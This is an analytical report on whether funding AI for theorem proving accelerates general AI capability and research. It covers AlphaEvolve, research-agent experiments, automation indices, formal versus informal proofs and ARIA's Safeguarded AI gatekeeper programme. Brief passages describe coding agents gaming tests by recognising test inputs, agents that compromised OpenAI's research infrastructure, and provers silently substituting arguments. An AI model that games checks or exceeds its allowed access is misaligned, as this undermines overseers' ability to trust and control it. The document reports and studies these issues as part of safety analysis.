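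The available results don't show a trend that could settle this. For one family of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the index on other reasoning tests was 94% at 1.5 billion weights, 10% at 7 billion and 60% at 14 billion. Some of this variation comes from the index itself, which makes these figures even less useful for predicting the effect in a much larger model.

The small studies do show that transfer from mathematics to related reasoning is possible, so setting τ to zero would be a mistake. They also show that the amount of transfer depends heavily on how developers train a model, so a single value of τ for all theorem proving is probably wrong.

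### General progress that produces proving skill

Progress in general reasoning and programming can also make models better at proving theorems. This seems to have happened to a large extent by 2026, since general-purpose models produced the Fermat proof and a perfect score on PutnamBench.

Huan and colleagues' results include a smaller example. Their reinforcement-learning model, which trained only on mathematics, scored 55.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students. The Qwen developers' general-purpose version of the same model scored 79.0% when it reasoned at length, so a developer can produce a model that is strong at mathematics without building a specialist one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general skills, because the general-purpose version had much more training, which probably included a lot of mathematics.

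It is hard to tell how much of a model's skill at proving theorems comes from general progress. A good programmer who understands mathematics already has much of the skill needed to write proofs in Lean, and the same may be true of a model. But developers may also train their general models on large numbers of Lean proofs, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to know whether they have.

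This makes it risky to infer transfer from the fact that proving and general ability have improved together. Suppose both advance by twelve months in a year. Training on proofs might have caused two months of the general progress, making τ about 0.17. Or it might have caused none, making τ zero, if larger models and better training methods improved both abilities. Test scores would look the same in both cases. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a grant for a better prover did more good than harm only if τ and ρ together were below 0.15, so this difference could decide whether the grant was worthwhile.

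If general progress produces most proving skill, general models will catch up with any specialised prover, and a grant for a specialised prover only matters until then. ARIA came to expect proving skill to arrive by default. On that view, the counterfactual share k is low, and refusing to fund provers would do little to slow general AI.

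## Whether mathematical AI speeds up AI research

Besides making a model more capable directly, progress in mathematical AI could speed up AI research, so that every later model arrives sooner. This speedup is ρ in the formula for differential safety value. It could eventually matter more than direct transfer because it can compound, with each better model speeding up the research that produces the next.

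Mathematical AI could speed up AI research in at least three ways:

- **Better algorithms.** An AI system finds a cheaper way to do some calculation that AI training depends on.
- **Borrowed methods.** Developers learn from mathematics how to make a model search for days or check its own work, and use the same methods in research agents.
- **Training environments.** Proof tasks supply hard problems with rewards that are difficult to cheat, and a model that trains on them becomes a better researcher.

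### AlphaEvolve's savings

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system for finding better algorithms. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, the user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple program that solves it badly. The user also provides an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

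1. It picks some of the better programs it has found so far.
2. Language models propose changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best correct programs join the collection.

The collection also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), so the search doesn't just produce variations on one idea.

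*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that better scheduling by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

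A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money to Google but is small compared with the usual pace of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves another 1% about every three days.

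The gains from improvements of this kind are also limited. If making the routine 23% faster saved 1% of training time, the routine originally took only about 5% of that time, so speeding it up can never save more than about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts of training it is good at improving, then slows when the other parts become the bottleneck.

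Theorem proving contributed little to these savings. AlphaEvolve runs programs and measures how well they perform, which requires no proof. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve also found new mathematical constructions, so a general method for improving code benefited both mathematics and AI training.

The method also depends on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The system optimises whatever the evaluator measures, so this work is difficult in much the same way as writing specifications.

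Others have already copied AlphaEvolve's method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Refusing to fund this kind of work would therefore do little to keep it from AI companies.

Formal proofs might help in a narrower way, by letting engineers adopt strange-looking code without having to understand it. An evaluator usually tests a faster routine only on sample inputs, whereas a proof could show that it always matches the old one. But fast routines often add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the proof would have to show that the error stays within a limit instead of showing that the results are identical. Such proofs would make efficiency gains safer to use, but AlphaEvolve's results suggest that developers can get many of these gains without them.

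### Whether methods from mathematics carry over

The companies founded to build mathematical AI aim to do more than prove theorems. Harmonic describes its goal as "mathematical superintelligence", and Math Inc. uses the phrase "verified superintelligence". Axiom announced in 2025 that it was building a self-improving reasoner, beginning with an AI mathematician. Of the three, Axiom's goal is the closest to automating AI research, because a self-improving system would do some of its own development. But these ambitions are not evidence that methods from mathematics will work in AI research.

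Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, although they didn't set out to test mathematical methods. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and specialised processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

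The agents set up and repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Each authoring agent could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The second agent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The authoring agents responded mostly by adding caveats and claiming less, while keeping the same weak experiments.

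One paper was about detecting when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own reviewer had already pointed out that six failures don't show that every other signal would fail. So the system could recognise the bad inference but didn't respond by doing better research, and more training in logic would not obviously fix that.

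Self-checking works better in Lean than in writing research papers, because in Lean the statement to be proved is fixed and the prover can't pass the check by proving a weaker one. An agent writing a paper can weaken its claim until the evidence supports it, which can leave the paper accurate but useless.

Searching for longer may help more. Both agents used less than half of their model credit, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its users told it not to give up, and similar persistence might have helped here. But the agents also have to know which ideas to persist with. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small experiments that could not show whether the ideas worked. Failed experiments are harder to interpret than the errors Lean gives for failed proof steps, because the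 idea may be wrong, the dataset may be too small or the code may have a bug.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers might be such judges, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. If the reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train research agents much as they train provers.

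The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Newer models have since overtaken the one the agents used, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and good individual decisions may not produce a good project.

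### Proof tasks as training environments

A model that learns by trial and error will exploit mistakes in how its trainers measure success. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A theorem prover has fewer such opportunities. If its trainers fix the statement and the allowed axioms, it can earn the reward only by producing a valid proof or finding a bug in the checker.

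A large supply of such problems could be valuable even if nobody used the theorems. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including the data used to refine a model after its initial training. They add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning. If Millidge is right, proof tasks could speed up AI progress as a new source of high-quality text could.

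Proof tasks may also be easier to run securely. A prover needs only a checker and a library of mathematics, so it can work without internet access. This could make proof tasks more attractive as companies tighten security. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI then did much less reinforcement learning while teams moved their work into a more secure environment.

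It is less clear that proof tasks would teach a model the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They think AI progress could plausibly accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, including optimising algorithms, much of mathematics and coding. Proof training seems most likely to improve skills of this kind, and research agents are already fairly good at them.

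Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which even gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' main weakness was poor judgement about which experiments were worth running and when a question had been answered. Training in environments that are harder to cheat would not by itself improve this judgement.

However, companies may not need much open-ended research to make progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much of their work depends on such research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. The more of the work consists of improving scores, the more proof training could speed it up.

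As with transfer, the effect of proof training on the speed of AI research depends on what developers would do instead. After OpenAI put new restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of processors assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that gave up proof training would probably reassign its processors in the same way.

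### What limits AI research

A lack of mathematical results may not be what limits AI progress, since deep learning has relied little on theorems so far. Engineers usually find by experiment that a new design works, and theorists explain why later, if at all. An AI system that could prove any theorem about neural networks would still need to know which theorems would lead to a better network, which people don't know either.

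This is a strong objection to the hope that new theorems will speed up AI research. It doesn't apply to proof tasks used as training environments, because developers can throw the theorems away and keep the model. It also doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, which finds faster programs without explaining why they work.

A broader objection is that AI research depends on scarce resources that mathematics can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They also cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so a good idea may achieve little without more processors.

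Human attention is another constraint. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) reports that by August the agents that employees used interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

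These limits greatly reduce what better mathematics alone can achieve. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including two days of mathematical work. A perfect AI mathematician would shorten it by at most two days, unless the mathematics led to an idea that made most of the experiments unnecessary. Such ideas have been rare in deep learning.

Formal verification could relieve one of these bottlenecks, human review of code. By June 2026, this review had become a constraint on Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If agents could prove that their changes were correct, people would have less to review. Suppose review takes one week of the ten-week project, and proofs make half of that review unnecessary. The project would then finish half a week sooner, which is more than the perfect mathematician saved.

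Verified software, which people usually count as a safety benefit, could also speed up AI research, because the same proofs that protect a company from its agents' mistakes would let it use more agents. The effect is limited for now because proofs need specifications, which many research tasks lack. An engineer can specify that a reorganised program should behave like the old one, but not that an experiment should produce an interesting result.

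### Measurements of AI research automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, where AI at least collaborates, and no measured area had reached AL5.

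Anthropic based these figures about itself on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast research advances, so it would rise without any acceleration if Claude led every task but took as long as a person.

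OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show similar growth. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

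OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a tiny share. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether such gains could make AI progress accelerate on its own, without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

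```
(progress in algorithms per unit of research effort)
  × (gain in research effort per unit of capability)
  × (gain in capability per unit of progress in algorithms)  >  1
```

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between computing power and capability. The condition then holds if the second quantity exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

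To estimate how close the companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and the benefit to engineers was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

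Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, question design and framing, and added that people struggle to judge their own gains accurately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4.4% per point.

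The gain per point has probably risen since then, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI could also speed up research a great deal without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. A company whose research moves 50% faster completes three years of work in two, which would leave people much less time to prepare for its results.

Faster research would advance safety as well as capability. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. Safety's share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out. Some safety research relies more on people than on computing power, so these figures may understate the effort that goes into safety. But if AI sped up all of Anthropic's research equally, most of the extra progress would probably be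 in capability.

### Isolating the contribution of mathematics

None of these measurements shows how much of the acceleration came from mathematical AI.

| Source | Main finding | Who supplied the data | Is mathematics separate from coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Claude leads 26% of the work | Anthropic, about itself | No |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI, about itself | No, it sorts work by research phase |
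| Wilmers and colleagues | Agents' interactive hours outnumber employees' hours six to one | Anthropic, about itself | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents did the engineering, but reviewers rejected both papers | Outside researchers | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 9% more productivity per point, when 15% is needed | Outside researchers, using Anthropic's staff survey | No |

If training on mathematics produced a tenth of the estimated gain of 9% per point, the gain without it would be about 8%. If it produced half, the gain without it would be 4.5%. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. Agents mostly write code and run experiments, which suggests coding skill contributes more than mathematics, but training on mathematics may have improved that coding skill.

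AI has improved at mathematics and at automating AI research over the same period, but this is only weak evidence that the first speeds up the second. As with transfer, the same training methods could have improved both.

AI companies could use their existing records to identify whether each improvement they add to a model's training depended on a new theorem, a search like AlphaEvolve's, or ordinary trial and error. That would show how much mathematics contributes through better algorithms. To measure the value of proof tasks as training, they could extend the Lean experiment proposed earlier by giving the trained copies the same unpublished research questions. If the copy trained on proofs chose better experiments, or abandoned bad ideas sooner for good reasons, there would be much more reason to worry about ρ.

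## Formal and informal mathematics compared as safety investments

Funders have to decide what to support before anyone runs those experiments. One choice is between AI that writes formal proofs and AI that writes informal ones. Both are improving without help from safety funders, so the value of a grant depends on what it would add.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that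 about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but nobody could have read most of the collection in that time.

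*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI referee that found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The paper cites OSVerify's own case studies, so it isn't independent evidence of how good the referee is. Its account is consistent with the view of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

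Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That is well below the overall figure of 42%, so the share of results with Lean proofs probably varies a lot between fields.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

A kernel rejects an invalid proof however convincing it sounds, but AI reviewers can miss the same mistake repeatedly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed the error, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without objecting. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated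 the new version.

The strongest safety argument for formal work is that repeated attempts don't help an AI system get a false statement past a proof checker's kernel. A false statement has no valid proof, so the kernel will reject every attempt unless it has a bug. Even a good referee offers limited protection against repeated attempts. Suppose a referee catches 95% of wrong proofs and an AI system submits 100 different wrong proofs of the same false statement. If the referee's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If developers train the system on the referee's verdicts, it will learn to write more proofs like the ones that got through.

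Formal work still depends on people translating statements correctly, and even careful people make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. They also found that another seven theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. By 2 October the best AI prover had proved 40 of the 50. When provers are this good, a mistake in the statement can easily be a bigger problem than a missing proof.

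Companies can also describe a correct formal result misleadingly. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, which is half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. A kernel can't settle this dispute, because it checks the proof and not the company's description of it.

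### When the formal and written proofs differ

A valid Lean proof of the right statement may not confirm the written proof it was translated from. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof into Lean. The proof was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The conclusion is true but the factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model replaced it with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof.

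Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the proof OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. One written lemma bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

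This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true or a program is secure, but it matters more to a theorist who wants to adapt the argument. Anyone who builds on the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on a claim that these Lean theorems don't establish. Alignment theorists would often be in this position, because they want to know why a method works and when it would fail.

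### Links to general capability

Skill at informal proof is probably closer to general capability than skill at formal proof. OpenAI's model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without a formal environment. A participant in a discussion by the Lean community (2025) said that OpenAI seemed to have used general training methods that don't need automatic checks. Methods that teach a model to argue well without a checker could also help it in law, business or AI research. Two members of the OpenAI team discussed with Scientific American how a system that can write complex proofs might help lead to artificial general intelligence.

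A funder who backs the strongest formal provers is backing general models, although a specialised prover such as NanoProof can be much narrower. There is too little evidence on whether training on formal proofs makes general models better at other things to show that formal training is safer than informal training.

### What companies will pay for anyway

AI companies are already paying for both formal and informal proofs. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, that it helped to formalize its model's proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. It estimated that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in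 mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

Formalization need not add much time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Companies also have a reason to formalize proofs, because doing so helps convince sceptical mathematicians. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first for this reason.

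Companies have less reason to make their formal proofs useful to other people. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 of OpenAI's formal projects with mathlib, Lean's main library. It measures how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and then reused it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of this possible saving and OpenAI's achieve 31%. If a proof takes 100 pages with every repetition written out and 40 pages with full reuse, it would take about 56 pages at mathlib's rate and about 81 at OpenAI's. Automated tactics explain some of the gap, but among proofs that don't use them, mathlib's still achieve 86% of the saving and OpenAI's 55%. A company can therefore publish a huge amount of formal mathematics without creating a library that others can easily build on.

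Lean's development also needs money that AI companies may not provide. Miranda wrote in April 2026 that the non-profit coordinating it was "fighting to stay funded", although companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind use Lean to check their models' proofs.

### Applications of formal and informal work

Formal work has a clear use in software because engineers can verify an encryption library with the same proof assistant, and often the same provers, that mathematicians use to check theorems. Most of the theorems themselves have no such use, so a funder who wants secure software should pay for work on software directly.

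Informal mathematics can deal with ideas that nobody has formalized. This may be its greatest advantage for alignment, where researchers often lack a precise question. Beth Barnes, for instance, found the flaw in debate as an oversight method by watching people try it, without a formal definition of a misleading argument. An informal proof can also supply useful ideas before anyone checks it. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of OpenAI's 372 families for new lemmas and constructions and left their correctness for later study. A theorist could search AI-written arguments about deception or corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) in the same way.

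Informal work is most useful for questions such as whether an AI system "really wants" to be honest, but its results there are also the hardest to trust, because mistakes are much harder to catch. When OSVerify reported errors in OpenAI's preprints, experts could confirm them because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. There is no comparable standard for arguments about an AI system's motives.

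### One model for both kinds of proof

The distinction between formal and informal provers is already becoming less clear. OpenAI used the same model to find its August results, help write the manuscripts and formalize the arguments. Proofs can also be translated easily between the two forms. *Erdos90*, by plby, gives a Lean version of an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to produce readable explanations of it.

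A funder can no longer assume that paying for a formal prover avoids advancing an informal one. Their outputs still differ, because a kernel can check a formal proof but not an informal one. The difficult part is making sure that the formal and informal versions of a proof mean the same thing.

Ordinary training doesn't encourage this. A system that earns a reward for any Lean proof of the right statement can replace the author's argument with a different one, and it has to if the written argument is wrong. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for undergraduates that tries not to repair proofs silently. A student types or photographs a proof, and the tool translates each step into Lean, checks it and translates the result back into ordinary language. It shows the student how it interpreted each step and marks the claims it couldn't verify, so the student can see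 whether a problem lies in the proof or in the translation.

Guo and colleagues studied LeanSide with 23 participants, so it is far from a tool for research mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They show that this is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve in every case. However, this result concerns the hardest possible cases. A practical tool can ask the author what an unclear sentence means, and LeanSide already highlights ambiguous references and shows how it interprets them.

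### Investments that remain distinct

Some investments favour safety more clearly than others, even if the same model writes both formal and informal proofs. The entries below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Investment | What it adds | Would companies pay for it anyway? | Main capability risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal libraries | Definitions and theorems that other people can reuse | Only partly | New problems for training models |
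| Checkers | Independent kernels and tools that confirm which statement a proof establishes | Partly, since they need them too | Rewards that are harder to cheat |
| Translation tools | Formal versions that preserve the author's meaning | Partly, but faithful translation seems a low priority | More formal data for training |
| Prover training | More proofs, found faster | Yes | Better general reasoning |

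Funders have some control over who benefits from a library. They can choose to pay for definitions from cryptography, operating systems or game theory, whereas they can't choose what other people will prove with a stronger prover. A lack of such definitions limits even the tests people set for AI. For its public leaderboard, Lean asks for problems that people can state mostly with mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of new ones. Many questions in alignment theory would need far more new definitions than that.

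Translation tools may be the most neglected of the four. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 fixes for mistranslations by early October. The audits of the *Annals* theorems suggest that existing models can find many such mistakes, so funders could pay for audits without training a new prover.

AI referees such as OSVerify are the most promising investment in informal mathematics, since alignment researchers could use them on arguments that nobody can yet formalize. But a reliable referee could also supply the reward for training AI research agents, so it carries more risk than a proof checker, which can only judge formal proofs. Funders can reduce this risk by paying to have existing models review particular alignment arguments instead of training better referees. Where researchers still lack a usable definition, paying people to develop one will probably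 help more than paying for either kind of prover.

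## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed its bet

In November 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder with safety motives, dropped its plan to spend £18 million on machine learning because it expected AI companies to produce much of the result anyway. The money came from Safeguarded AI, a programme with a total budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA published its reasoning both before and after the decision, which funders rarely do.

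### The 2024 plan

David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme to put that paper's framework into practice. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what an autonomous AI agent would do in the real world and lets it act only within agreed limits. He thought existing safety tests could not provide this assurance, because they put a finite list of questions to a model and a user may ask something else. He wanted a guarantee of roughly this form:

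```
for every plausible starting condition C:
    the probability that the AI system acts unsafely from C is at most p
```

His example specification requires the AI system to have a less than one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the system runs a power grid, a blackout at a hospital counts against it when its own decisions caused the blackout, but not when a storm would have cut off the hospital anyway.

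The programme had three parts, and Dalrymple intended each to answer an objection:

| Part | Planned work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI systems that help to write models, search for proofs and train controllers that people can verify | Verified systems could not compete economically |
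| Applications | A working system in a field such as power grids, supply chains or clinical trials | Nobody would use verified systems even if they existed |

The scaffolding would be open source, but a single British organisation would do the machine learning in secret, and a board would decide what to release. Dalrymple justified these restrictions by saying that the machine learning work "would substantially facilitate AI misuse". Criminals could also use a method that makes an AI system reliably meet any specification.

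Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and companies compete over AI. In a later revision of the thesis, he used a simple game to show how. He guessed that the players thought a safe path would take 30 years of research and earn only 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, so they had no interest in cooperating. If a successful programme changed those estimates to 13 years and 6%, each player would have good reason to take the safe path, provided the others did too.

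### Stopping the machine-learning phase

ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, then give the whole £18 million to one non-profit organisation. It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably choose no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

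Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default".

This forecast has held up well for proof search. Within a year, general-purpose models were solving nearly every task on several software-verification benchmarks. But the machine-learning phase also aimed to produce AI systems that could model real-world processes, and controllers with guaranteed limits on how often they fail. METR's figures mostly concern software tasks, so they are much weaker evidence about these aims. AI companies have a commercial reason to train models that program better, but little reason to train a power-grid controller with a certified failure rate. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would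 arrive by default, and the gatekeeper may have needed the others most.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for applications such as grids and supply chains, although existing projects continued. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way than a general-purpose chatbot to give people access to powerful AI. It concluded that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both good and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if a criminal can use an equally capable model without one.

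### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. In May 2026 she set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into tools and gave up much of the hope for a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme would instead make society more resilient, starting with its software.

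The tools are for large groups of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs under human supervision. The last column of this table gives this report's judgement, not ARIA's, of where each kind of work fits in the illustrative model.

| Work on tools | Aim | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A common language for many kinds of system | Raises σ, because people can specify more things |
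| Infrastructure | Storage and checking fast enough for many agents at once | Speeds up proving |
| Interaction between people and AI | Help with writing and auditing specifications | Raises σ |
| Social and institutional work | Fair ways to decide what a specification should require | Raises σ where people disagree |

The theory has to cover systems whose parts behave in different ways. In a waterworks, for instance, a valve is either open or closed, the water level changes continuously and the rainfall is partly random. Engineers usually describe each of these in a different mathematical language, but a proof about the whole waterworks needs one language that covers them all. In June 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a single definition of such languages, about as long as a dissertation.

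The infrastructure would work like a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Each agent would have its own copy, so thousands could try different proofs without waiting for each other. The system would keep failed attempts so that other agents could learn from them. When two agents made conflicting changes, the system would report which requirement the combination broke.

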